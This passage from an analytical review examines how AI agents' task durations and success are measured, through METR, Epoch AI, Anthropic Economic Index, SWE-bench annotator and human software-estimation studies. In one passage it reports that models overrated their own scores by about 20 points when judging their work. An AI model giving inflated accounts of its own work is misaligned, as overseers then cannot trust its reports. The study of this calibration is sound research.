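Studies in which models predict their own run time provide some indirect evidence. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to predict how many seconds they would take on each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarizing a text, and then had them do the tasks. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically overestimated by a factor of about six and GPT-4o by a factor of nearly four, often giving durations that would suit a person. Two small open models typically underestimated, and their predictions did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

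Garikaparthi also made 11 pairs in which the task labeled as harder finished sooner. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two of them, which is worse than guessing, so it seems to have judged duration by apparent difficulty. Eleven pairs are weak evidence, and the tasks in one pair differed by less than a second. But a model that estimated human durations the same way would overestimate the time needed for a clever puzzle and underestimate the time needed for an afternoon's work copying figures between spreadsheets.

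AgentTime reports mixed results. In a preliminary study, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 predicted how long they would take to rebuild programs from scratch, and both guessed about an hour and a half for most programs. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its guesses look well calibrated, but GPT-5.5 took only 17.5 minutes. The values of b were 0.24 and 0.19, so each model gave nearly the same prediction every time. The main experiment used three newer models and 222 tasks, ranging from quiz questions to research projects. There b was 0.89 for two models and 1.12 for the third, so the predictions showed hardly any compression, though most were still too long.

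The newer models may be better at estimating task durations. It is also much easier to tell a quiz question from a research project than to tell one program rebuild from another. If this difference between the tasks is the main reason, compression should be severe within a narrow kind of work, such as software tickets, and milder across a mixture like Claude.ai's conversations. An average over all conversations would then be more trustworthy than a comparison among coding tasks.

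These studies test how well agents estimate their own run time, rather than how long a human would take, which is the estimate this reference is mainly about. Garikaparthi points out that a model's training text contains plenty of information about how long people take, whereas its own speed depends on hardware and network delays that it can't observe. Failure to estimate its own run time is therefore only weak evidence that a model fails to estimate human durations.

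Models also give different estimates for a person's time and their own. In AgentTime's wording experiment, Fable 5's estimates for a skilled human were about four times as long as those for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about three times as long. For a reimplementation of LuaJIT, a fast engine for the programming language Lua, Fable 5 predicted 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person. Nobody timed a person on these tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the human estimates are accurate.

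### Success rates by estimated duration

Longer tasks are evidence of autonomy only if the agent completes them, and the January 2026 Economic Index provides some evidence on whether Claude does. Appel and colleagues used a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude, all from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how long each item would take a human and judged whether it had succeeded. The researchers then compared success rates with estimated durations across O*NET tasks.

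On the API, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks estimated at under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks estimated at over five hours. A straight line fitted to the data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, the success rate fell much more slowly, and the line reaches 50% only when extended to about 19 hours. Anthropic's (2026) summary of the report compares both figures with METR's 50% time horizon of about two hours for Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of the data, and explains that the methods differ.

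The methods differ too much for either 3.5 or 19 hours to be a time horizon in METR's sense. METR runs automatic tests or other fixed checks on the work, while Claude read the transcript and judged its own performance. Appel and colleagues compared such judgments with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and call their measures directionally accurate. But a transcript often ends before anyone runs the code or sends the letter, so it may not show whether the work succeeded.

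Models can also judge their own work poorly. In AgentTime's preliminary study, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores on the program rebuilds by an average of 20 percentage points, though the newer Opus 5 usually underrated its own. If Claude overrates its work by the same amount at every duration, the curve is too high but has the right slope. But Claude could easily overrate long work more, because mistakes in it are easier to miss, and then the curve would also be too flat.

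Users' choices flatten the curve further. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas people bring Claude the tasks they think it can do. Suppose Claude could complete only 30 out of 100 day-long tasks, but users recognized 50 of the 70 it would fail and did those themselves. Claude would then succeed on 30 of the 50 it received, or 60%. Appel and colleagues note that a better model might not raise the curve, because people would respond by giving it harder work.

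In chat, users also correct Claude along the way. If a job has five parts and Claude gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes all five without help in 8% of cases. If the user notices each failure and has Claude retry each failed part up to twice, the job succeeds 72% of the time, with no change in Claude's ability. The 19-hour figure therefore describes a person and Claude working together, and is very little evidence of Claude's autonomy.

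The API figure is closer to unassisted work because each record is a single prompt and response. But some records come from the middle of a longer session, so the prompt may include earlier corrections, and later ones may be missing. The 3.5-hour figure also depends on how the researchers grouped the data. Across all API records, the success rate was 49%, even though the average estimated duration was only 1.7 hours. This is probably because the line gives rare and common O*NET tasks equal weight, while a few common tasks dominate the traffic. Fixing software errors alone accounts for one record in ten, and software requests succeed less often than average, at least in chat.

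Grouping also hides the success rate at any particular length. An O*NET task that averages five hours could consist entirely of one-hour jobs that usually succeed and nine-hour jobs that usually fail. METR avoids this problem by fitting its curve to individual attempts.

Errors in the duration estimates also affect the slope. If Claude rates some one-hour tasks at five hours, easy work is counted among the long tasks and inflates their success rate, which makes the curve too flat. The opposite error is possible because Claude judges both duration and success from the same transcript. If a conversation looks like a struggle, Claude might give the task a longer duration and also judge it a failure, which would make the curve too steep.

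The 19-hour figure is especially sensitive to the slope of the line. Chat conversations averaged 67% success and 3.1 hours, so the success rate must fall by about one percentage point per hour to reach 50% at 19 hours. If it fell by 1.5 points per hour, it would reach 50% at about 14 hours, and if it fell by 0.7, at about 27. Still, success declined with estimated duration on both platforms, which is some evidence that the estimates track difficulty, though not that a task rated at five hours takes a person five hours.

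### Later Economic Index reports

Anthropic (2026) updated these measures in March with February data. The average estimated human time on Claude.ai had fallen by about two minutes, or around 1%, since November. At first sight, this contrasts sharply with the steep rise in long Codex requests that OpenAI reports over an overlapping period.

The fall in Claude.ai's average estimated task time probably has more to do with who uses each product than with what the models can do. New users were asking Claude.ai about sports results and home repairs, while coding work was moving to Claude Code, whose traffic appears in the API data. The average for one product can therefore fall even if people delegate longer tasks to AI overall. The API data might not show such a rise either, because Claude Code splits a coding job into many smaller calls, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks. A forty-hour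 job could appear in the data as many short ones.

The March report's main text has no new curve of success by duration, but it shows that success also depends on the user. Claude again judged whether conversations succeeded, and people who had joined at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Among conversations about the same narrow task, the gap was about 3 points. The longer-term users may have learned to prompt better, or people who got poor results may have left. In either case, the success rate for tasks of a given length can change while the model stays the same.

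In June, Anthropic (2026) replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and added Claude Code and its agent product Cowork to the analysis, so a change in estimated duration between the earlier reports and this series could come from the new sample. The June report also measures steering more directly. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt. The requests were similar, so an estimate of human time would probably have been about the same for both, and would not have shown the difference in how much people left to the agent.

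## Finished code: models judging how long the work would have taken

An estimate based on a request also includes work the agent never finished. Two studies from 2026 largely avoid this problem by having AI models estimate human time from completed code. METR studied its own staff's sessions with Claude Code. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, studied changes that developers had merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex.

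### How METR rated its staff's sessions

METR was looking for a cheaper alternative to experiments in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. In February 2026, it published an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January.

Transcripts can be very long, so OpenAI's GPT-4o first summarized what Claude had done between user messages, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then read the shortened transcript and sorted the user's requests into successes and failures. For the successes, it estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the project would need to produce the same output.

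METR instructed GPT-5 to count no time for work the user had rejected or abandoned, for setting up agents, for explaining code that Claude had just written, or for fixing trivial bugs that Claude had introduced. For a long design document, GPT-5 was to count only the time needed to arrive at the design. Without such rules, the estimates would include an agent's detours as human work. An agent that writes a bug, finds it and fixes it leaves a longer transcript than one that gets the code right the first time, but an engineer would need the same amount of time to produce the finished code in either case.

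METR calculated a time savings factor by dividing each day's estimate by the time the person had spent. It measured that time by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, and counted each window once even if they typed in several sessions. A person active for two hours on work estimated to take eight hours would have a factor of 4. Windows in which the agent ran but the person typed nothing don't count, so longer unattended runs raise the factor.

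The seven people's average factors ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 after allowing for variation between days. The person with the highest factor used Claude Code for about 11 hours on a typical active day. At a factor of 11.6, that implies roughly 130 hours of unassisted work per day, or more than three ordinary working weeks. METR treats the factors as a soft upper bound on how much more productive people became.

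### A check against other estimates

To check GPT-5's estimates, METR compared them with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own sessions, and one estimated eight sessions from the resulting code changes and issues alone. The log correlation was 0.83, with a wide 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.91 because there were so few sessions. GPT-5 was usually within a factor of 2 to 3 of the human estimate.

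METR notes that 0.83 is higher than the correlations Anthropic found on software tickets, including for the developers' own estimates. But Anthropic compared estimates with logged hours, whereas METR compared them with other estimates. Nobody had timed a person doing the 34 tasks by hand. If GPT-5 and the staff both judged a task by how much code it produced, they could agree closely and both be wrong.

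GPT-5 also gave longer times than the humans in most of the 34 cases. It tended to count a session as successful when a user quit without complaining. It rated each session separately, so it could credit an attempt that the user later undid or repeated. The staff were specialists in their own projects and would probably have worked faster than a generic experienced engineer.

METR then asked several of the staff, over a few days, how many times faster Claude Code had made their work. Every answer was below the point estimate based on GPT-5's ratings, and most were below its 90% interval. Even these answers may be too high, since developers in METR's early-2025 experiment overestimated AI's effect on their task times by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026). The estimated factors are good enough to tell a twofold saving from a hundredfold one, but they are weak evidence that someone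 saved a factor of 6 rather than 3.

### Merged changes in the Codex repository

Epoch AI adapted METR's method to 7,524 changes merged between April 2025 and June 2026. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) read each change's title, description, commit messages and line counts, plus a sample of the changed code. Each model estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would need to produce exactly that change without AI, including tests and debugging.

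Epoch took the median of the three estimates and split it evenly across the days the contributor committed code for that change. It then added up the hours for each contributor-day, its term for one person's work on one day. The results cover 41 collaborators with write access to the repository. The brackets show 90% intervals.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | Rated 12 hours or more | Rated 24 hours or more |
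|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% (10.0–21.6) | 2.0% (0.7–5.8) |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% (5.3–9.5) | 0.7% (0.3–1.8) |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% (5.7–9.2) | 1.0% (0.5–2.0) |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% (16.0–20.1) | 5.1% (4.1–6.5) |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% (22.7–27.7) | 8.2% (6.8–9.9) |

Epoch's headline comparison is a fourfold rise, from 2.0% in the first quarter to 8.2% in the last. But the 2.0% represents just two days out of 101, and the share fell to 0.7% in the next quarter before rising almost twelvefold. The dip at 24 hours could easily be chance. The fall at 12 hours, from 14.9% to 7.1%, is harder to attribute to chance because the intervals don't overlap. Perhaps people wrote bigger pieces of code while the project was new, as the repository had only launched in April 2025.

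The share in the last quarter is clearly higher, whichever quarter is the baseline. But the intervals are probably too narrow, because Epoch treats every contributor-day as independent, and a few prolific people could account for many of the long days.

The eightfold growth in the share of daily totals above 24 hours also makes the change in an ordinary day look larger than it was. If the totals follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the published shares imply that the median daily total rose by about two thirds, from just under 4 hours in the last quarter of 2025 to just over 6 in the second quarter of 2026.

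A rating above 24 hours doesn't prove that the work was done in one day. An engineer who worked three eight-hour days without AI and committed everything on the third would get a 24-hour rating for that day. If engineers now commit their work in larger batches, the share of long days would rise even if their output stayed the same. Epoch acknowledges that it has no independent record to check how it assigned work to days.

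### Agreement between model judges

The three models' estimates put the changes in a similar order of size, with log correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between models. The estimated hours still differed, and on the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

Epoch's headline result depends heavily on the absolute number of hours estimated. If the median estimates were half the true times, a day rated at 12 hours would represent 24. The share of days above 24 hours in the last quarter would then be 25.1% instead of 8.2%, and its growth since the third quarter of 2025 would be 3.5-fold instead of nearly twelvefold.

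Agreement on the order is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the models may share errors. Suppose that, on a log scale, true duration explains 48% of the variation in each model's estimates, an error common to all the models explains another 48%, and each model's own error explains the last 4%. The models' estimates would then correlate at 0.96 with each other but at only 0.69 (the square root of 0.48) with the true durations.

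The three models may share errors because they all read the same descriptions and code samples. Models also make similar mistakes on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fit job descriptions with human ratings. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, and more accurate models shared more of their errors.

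Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much such overlap reduces the value of a panel. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli's nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At Kim and colleagues' correlation of 0.65, three judges would be equivalent to about 1.3. Using a different type of judge may not help much, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and specialized decision models. None of these studies involved time estimates, so the figure for Epoch's panel could be higher or lower.

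Epoch AI also tested whether more reasoning or more information would alter the models' estimates. On 20 randomly chosen code changes, extended reasoning shifted the median estimate by about 10%. Adding file-reading tools and the full code typically made no further difference. Reading only a sample of the code therefore seems to have done little harm, but these tests might not reveal a mistaken assumption about how fast people program.

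The same three models rated every quarter's changes, so switching estimators can't explain the trend, but a change in the code itself still could.

### When agents write longer code

Epoch asked the models to estimate the time needed to reproduce each change exactly. If an agent writes 150 lines where an engineer would have written 100, the estimate includes the time to write the extra 50, even if the software does nothing more. Even accurate estimates could therefore overstate how much useful work got done.

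*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI fixes on SWE-bench Verified with the human fixes for the same problems. The comparison covered only AI fixes that passed the tests, and it ignored new files and changes to test code. For every model, more than 15% of the fixes were over 1.5 times as long as the human fix, and newer models tended to write longer fixes. Two small AI models reviewed the longer fixes and most often attributed the extra length to wordy code and changes beyond what the problem required.

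If the same thing happened in the Codex repository, estimates for equally useful changes would have risen over time. This would be estimator drift even though the estimators stayed the same. A day of code that should be estimated at 16 hours would be estimated at 24 if every change became 50% longer and the estimates rose in proportion. In the latest quarter, about 17% of contributor-days were estimated at between 12 and 24 hours, so moderate padding could push many of them past 24.

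The amount of padding in this repository is unclear. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that submissions by the agents Claude and Devin changed more lines than human submissions, while those by GitHub's Copilot changed fewer. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found medians of 495 changed lines for Claude Code, 63 for Codex and 52 for humans in data from December 2024 to July 2025. OpenAI's engineers presumably use Codex, so it is reassuring that its median is only modestly higher than the human one. But people give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves, and these data end before most of the rise that Epoch reports.

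A change can also take longer to write by hand because it duplicates existing code. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely new functions resembled existing ones in 617 submissions to one project. The average redundancy score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for humans. An engineer who knew the project might have spent five minutes calling the existing function, while a model rating the finished change would count the time needed to write the new one.

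Epoch told its models that lines of code are a weak signal and that large mechanical edits should get small estimates. Researchers could easily test whether the models discounted padding by giving them the human and AI fixes for the same problem and checking whether the longer fix gets a longer estimate.

Inferences from code volume alone rest on a similar assumption. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output at Anthropic, provided that each line of code is as good and as concise as before.

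### What acceptance adds

Despite these problems, merged code is much better evidence of completed work than a request. Someone responsible for the project decided to keep it, which is a higher standard than passing automated tests. METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed automated tests, even after METR adjusted for their tendency to reject some good human work. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback.

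Merged changes also tend to last. Kraishan found that developers reverted 6.1% of Codex's merged changes within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of human ones. Kraishan identified reverts from commit messages, so the count would miss code that someone rewrote without saying so. Even so, the result gives little reason to think projects accept large amounts of agent code and then throw it away.

The test of success was weaker for METR's transcripts, because GPT-5 counted a request as successful if the user moved on without complaint. A failed request would therefore count as a success if the user gave up quietly or only found the bug later.

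Neither kind of acceptance measures how independently the agent worked. Epoch's models would give the same rating to a change that an engineer typed by hand, one that an agent produced from a single prompt, and one that an agent produced after fifty corrections. METR's factor reflects independence better, because the time a person spends correcting an agent lowers it. But an hour spent writing careful instructions before the agent starts also lowers it.

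People still do much of the directing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to list the meaningful decisions in Claude Code sessions and attribute each to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it, so much of the finished code is a joint product.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

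When AI makes a kind of work faster, people do more of it, including work that wasn't worth doing before. Economists call this substitution. It biases estimates of time savings upward because they assume people would have done all the same work without AI.

To illustrate the problem, METR (2026) describes an engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on code changes. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five, so the engineer produces 4 documents and 0.8 code changes a day. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour, so the engineer produces 4 of each a day.

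The new output would take 24 hours by hand (4 × 1 + 4 × 5), so the time savings factor is 3. The old output would take 4.8 hours with AI, which gives a factor of only 1.67. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises by a factor of 2.24, between the two. The engineer would therefore reach Epoch's 24-hour mark when the value of a day's work had only slightly more than doubled.

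This ordering holds generally if people know how much AI speeds up each task and choose their tasks to get the most value. METR's transcripts and Epoch's merged changes both consist of work people chose when AI was available, so both give the larger figure.

There is some evidence on the size of the bias. In METR's validation sample, the staff member who estimated times for eight sessions would not have done about 3.5 of them without AI, and these made up roughly 47% of the estimated time. If that work were worthless, a factor of 4 would fall to about 2.1. Anthropic found that 27% of its employees' Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as optional dashboards. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked.

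Substitution weakens claims about autonomy less than claims about labor saved. An agent that builds an unnecessary dashboard without help has still worked autonomously, so the estimated hours are some evidence of what it can do. They are much weaker evidence of how much labor it saved, and projections for the whole economy based on them have the same problem.

The two questions have different answers in one METR session, where a user had Claude evaluate 23 software tools against a specification with only two messages. GPT-5 estimated that the work would take a person 785 minutes, 196 times as long as the user had spent. Someone working by hand might have tested only three or four promising tools. The estimate also averages about 34 minutes per tool, so as evidence of autonomy the job may be closer to 23 half-hour tasks than to one 13-hour task.

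Substitution also makes it hard to replace the estimates with timed work. In an experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) paid developers to record their time on tasks with and without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI saves the most time and where a timed comparison would be most useful.

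### Several agents per person

Some developers in that experiment also struggled to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent ran. Working this way can raise a person's output without any change in what a single agent can do. If an engineer runs four agents and each finishes a six-hour task, Epoch AI records 24 hours of work for that day, even though no agent completed a task longer than six hours.

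METR's data suggest this matters. The table gives the average number of main agents each person had running during active periods, excluding the subagents those agents launched. The last column divides the time savings factor by that number.

| Staff member | Main agents at once | Time savings factor | Factor per main agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| B | 1.52 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| C | 1.40 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
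| D | 1.17 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| G | 1.05 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Person A's factor is 5.5 times person G's, but only 2.5 times as large per agent. Dividing by the number of agents is a crude adjustment, because people who run more agents may also choose more suitable tasks or write better instructions. Person A often has more than ten sessions open, switches between projects, and writes detailed plans that sometimes let agents run alone for one to three hours or more.

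All seven people used the same product in the same month, so progress in AI can't explain the differences between them. If the other six had adopted A's habits in February, the group's average factor might have risen sharply without any new model. A rise in Epoch's daily totals could also come from a change in habits.

Other evidence suggests that the size of individual tasks has grown more moderately. Anthropic estimated what the work in Claude Code sessions would cost on a freelance marketplace, and found that the average session's value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. That is less than the rise of about two thirds implied for the median day in the Codex repository. The two figures cover different people and use different units, but together they are consistent with people finishing more tasks per day as well as somewhat bigger ones.

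Epoch could use the ratings it already has to distinguish bigger changes from more changes per person, by publishing the estimated hours per merged change and the number of changes per person each day. Bigger changes would be better evidence of autonomy, because once agents can work alone for an hour, a person can go from running two of them to running ten without any agent working alone for longer. But a bigger change could also come from a person combining several agents' work.

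## Estimates by human experts: benchmark annotators and software developers

People can also estimate how long a task would take without doing it, and researchers often treat these estimates as the standard a model should meet. The best-known expert estimates come with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in August 2024.

### How annotators labeled the tasks

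OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 Python developers screened 1,699 issues from open-source projects, with three people reviewing each one. Their main job was to filter out vague descriptions and unfair tests, but they also sorted each issue into one of four bands by how long a fix would take: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or over four hours. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* define this duration as the time an experienced engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code would need to understand the problem, find a solution and write it.

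The setup probably led annotators to underestimate how long the fixes would take. They had already opened the accepted fix when they answered, and a three-line change looks quick when someone else has worked out which lines to change. Their labels also assume an engineer who can solve the problem, although OpenAI expects that a typical engineer would fail to solve some of them.

Most of the tasks are short. Annotators estimated that 196 of the 500 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Epoch AI counted three that would take more than four hours.

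### A doubling time of 70 days

Kwa and colleagues used these labels to check the trend they had found on METR's tasks, where most durations came from timing people. They replaced each band with the geometric mean of its limits, which gave values of 3.9, 30, 120 and 480 minutes, and fitted time horizons for six models released between late 2023 and the end of 2024. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days among 2024 models on METR's tasks. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 37 on SWE-bench Verified and about 6 on METR's tasks.

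| Model | 50% horizon, METR's tasks | 50% horizon, SWE-bench Verified labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 min | 5.9 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 min | 16.9 min |
| o1 | 39.2 min | 51.2 min |

o1's horizon is roughly the same in both columns, but the two weakest models' horizons are seven to eight times shorter with SWE-bench Verified's labels than on METR's tasks. From GPT-4 1106 to o1, the horizon rose 4.6-fold on METR's tasks and 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

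Kwa and colleagues attribute this to annotators underestimating the easiest tasks the most. Tasks labeled 3.9 minutes took 33 minutes on average when METR timed people, while tasks labeled 120 minutes took 132. Weak models mostly succeed on easy tasks, so labels that are too short for those tasks make weak models look weaker than they are and make progress since then look faster.

These labels exaggerate differences in duration instead of compressing them. In the formula used earlier for Claude's estimates, b is about 2.5 between these two bands, so a doubling in true duration multiplies the label by more than five. The doubling time measured with the labels is the true doubling time divided by b, so a doubling time of 70 days on the labels corresponds to about 170 days on timed work. The labeling error is therefore easily large enough to explain the gap.

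The correction is rough, however. Nobody timed any tasks in the band from 15 minutes to an hour, which contains half the benchmark. The shortest band's label of 3.9 minutes implies a lower limit of one minute. With a lower limit of five minutes, the label would be 8.7 minutes and b about 1.9. The horizons of the two weakest models are shorter than any label in the benchmark, so they are extrapolated from the fitted curve.

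Other factors may also have steepened the trend. Kwa and colleagues took the models' results from the benchmark's public records, which cover agents built in different ways. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's score on a related set of tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software around it. If newer models ran in better software, their horizons would rise for reasons unrelated to the labels. Newer models may also have seen more of the solutions in training.

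The labels may also have been right for the engineers the annotators had in mind, who knew the code, whereas METR's contractors were new to it. If getting oriented in the code took the contractors half an hour, a 4-minute fix would take 34 minutes but a two-hour job would take only two and a half hours, which is close to the pattern in the timings. The horizon would then really have doubled faster when measured against engineers who knew the code. The contractors' times are probably the better scale for autonomy, since an agent also starts without knowing the project, but the choice of reference person can change the measured growth rate as well as the level.

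The 70-day figure is now mainly of historical interest. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* included the same labels, with more standardized test runs, as one of several benchmarks. It found doubling times of two to six months for software, math and science questions, though the trends are fairly sensitive to the assumed distribution of task lengths. OpenAI has since stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because, as *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, they increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw during training. The benchmark also has only three tasks over four hours, so it can't measure agents with much longer horizons. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken in SWE-Bench Pro, the successor OpenAI had recommended.

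### How accurate software estimates are

Software developers routinely estimate their own work. Derek Jones, who collects data on software projects, summarizes how accurate these estimates are in *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research*, a May 2026 post on Shape of Code. For tasks of a few hours, about a third of estimates are accurate, two thirds are within a factor of two and 95% are within a factor of four. If errors of more than a factor of two are equally likely in either direction, roughly one in six tasks estimated at four hours will take more than eight.

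Even these figures may overstate how accurately people estimate. One of the largest public datasets comes from SiP, a British software company whose 22 developers made more than 10,000 task estimates between 2004 and 2014. Of the 1,525 tasks they estimated at one hour, 44% have a recorded time of exactly one hour. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) reports that staff usually entered their hours at the end of the day and had to account for seven hours. Some of the agreement between estimates and records therefore comes from rounding, and some may come from people fitting the work to the time they had allowed.

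The estimates are also rounded. Six values account for 54% of them, with peaks at 7, 14, 21 and 28 hours because SiP's working day was seven hours long. This rounding matters for any count of tasks above a threshold. Where the working day is eight hours long, many estimates will probably be exactly eight hours, and a count with an eight-hour threshold will depend heavily on whether it includes them.

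*What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) puts the average overrun for whole projects at around 30%, with little improvement since the 1980s. A major reason is that clients choose the cheapest bid, which is often the one that underestimated the work. In-house projects show no tendency toward underestimation and may even be overestimated. SiP added 5% to 20% to its estimates because clients minded late work more than cautious promises.

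Accuracy also varies between individuals. In *The CESAW dataset* (2021), it varied more than tenfold between inspectors estimating inspection tasks on a single project. People tend to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate, and Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) reports that practice doesn't make them more accurate.

### Do people overestimate long tasks or short ones?

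On this question, the literature seems to contradict what Anthropic found for Claude. Claude overestimated short tickets and underestimated long ones. Developers appear to do the opposite. Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2021* (2021) gives a formula that fits most of the projects Jones has studied:

actual time ≈ K × estimate^0.9

K is a constant that differs between projects. Because the exponent is below 1, actual times grow more slowly than estimates, which suggests that people underestimate short tasks and overestimate long ones. In the SiP data the exponent is 0.87, and tasks estimated at 100 hours took 63 on average.

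Much of the contradiction comes from how the tasks are sorted. The formula predicts the actual time from the estimate. Tasks with the highest estimates include many that the developer overestimated, so their actual times tend to be lower than estimated. Sorting by actual time has the opposite effect. The longest tasks include many that ran into unexpected problems, so their estimates look too low.

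The same data can show both patterns. Straight-line fits on logarithmic scales give one slope for predicting actual time from the estimate and another for predicting the estimate from actual time. The product of the two slopes equals the share of variation explained. Jones's formula has a first slope of about 0.9 and often explains about half the variation, so the second slope is about 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. A tenfold rise in actual time therefore goes with only a 3.6-fold rise in the estimate. The second slope is the b used earlier for Claude, which was at most about 0.46 on Anthropic's tickets. The SiP estimates were better, with a second slope of about 0.8. By this measure, human estimates are compressed too, though probably less than Claude's.

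When Jones and Cullum fitted the median instead of the mean, the exponent for SiP rose to 1.0. In that fit, the typical task took about as long as estimated, whatever its size. Most of the apparent bias seems to come from a minority of tasks with large estimation errors.

### Estimating one's own work and somebody else's

For 86% of the tasks in the SiP data, the same developer made the estimate and did the work. SWE-bench annotators instead estimated how long an imaginary engineer would take, which is closer to what a model does when it estimates how long a request would take a human.

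Estimating how long someone else's work will take is probably harder than estimating one's own. About 95% of developers' estimates are within a factor of four of the recorded time, compared with 80% of METR researchers' estimates of other people's tasks. Developers know their own speed and can often adjust the work to match the estimate, while someone estimating for a stranger has neither advantage. Jørgensen points to Parkinson's law, the idea that work expands to fill the time available, as one reason a high estimate can turn out to be accurate. But the size of the gap is uncertain because the two groups estimated different tasks, and METR compared its estimates with a task's typical length instead of one person's recorded time.

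In a study described in The Psychologist, researchers asked 94 IT professionals about a hypothetical developer, so the respondents had no personal motive to look fast or careful. They still expected the developer to get proportionally more done in 20 hours than in 100. No such difference appeared when the researchers asked how long a smaller or larger amount of work would take, so the bias depended on how they asked the question.

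### What developers believed about AI

Estimating how much time AI saves is even harder, because it requires two durations for the same task and people see only one. METR tested such estimates directly in the first half of 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each task.

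Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their task times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with actual times at 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. But they were wrong about the difference AI made. Each task was done only once, so nobody could compare its times with and without AI and notice the mistake.

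The slowdown may apply only to people who knew large, mature codebases very well and used the tools of early 2025. The developers' misjudgment is more relevant here, because every time-savings factor depends on a duration that nobody observed. Their belief was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80). If people who now report working three times as fast were wrong by the same factor, they would actually be working about twice as fast, though there is no particular reason to expect the same error.

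### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began the second trial mentioned earlier in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. As of METR's February 2026 update, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but taken at face value, the results suggest that AI had started to help.

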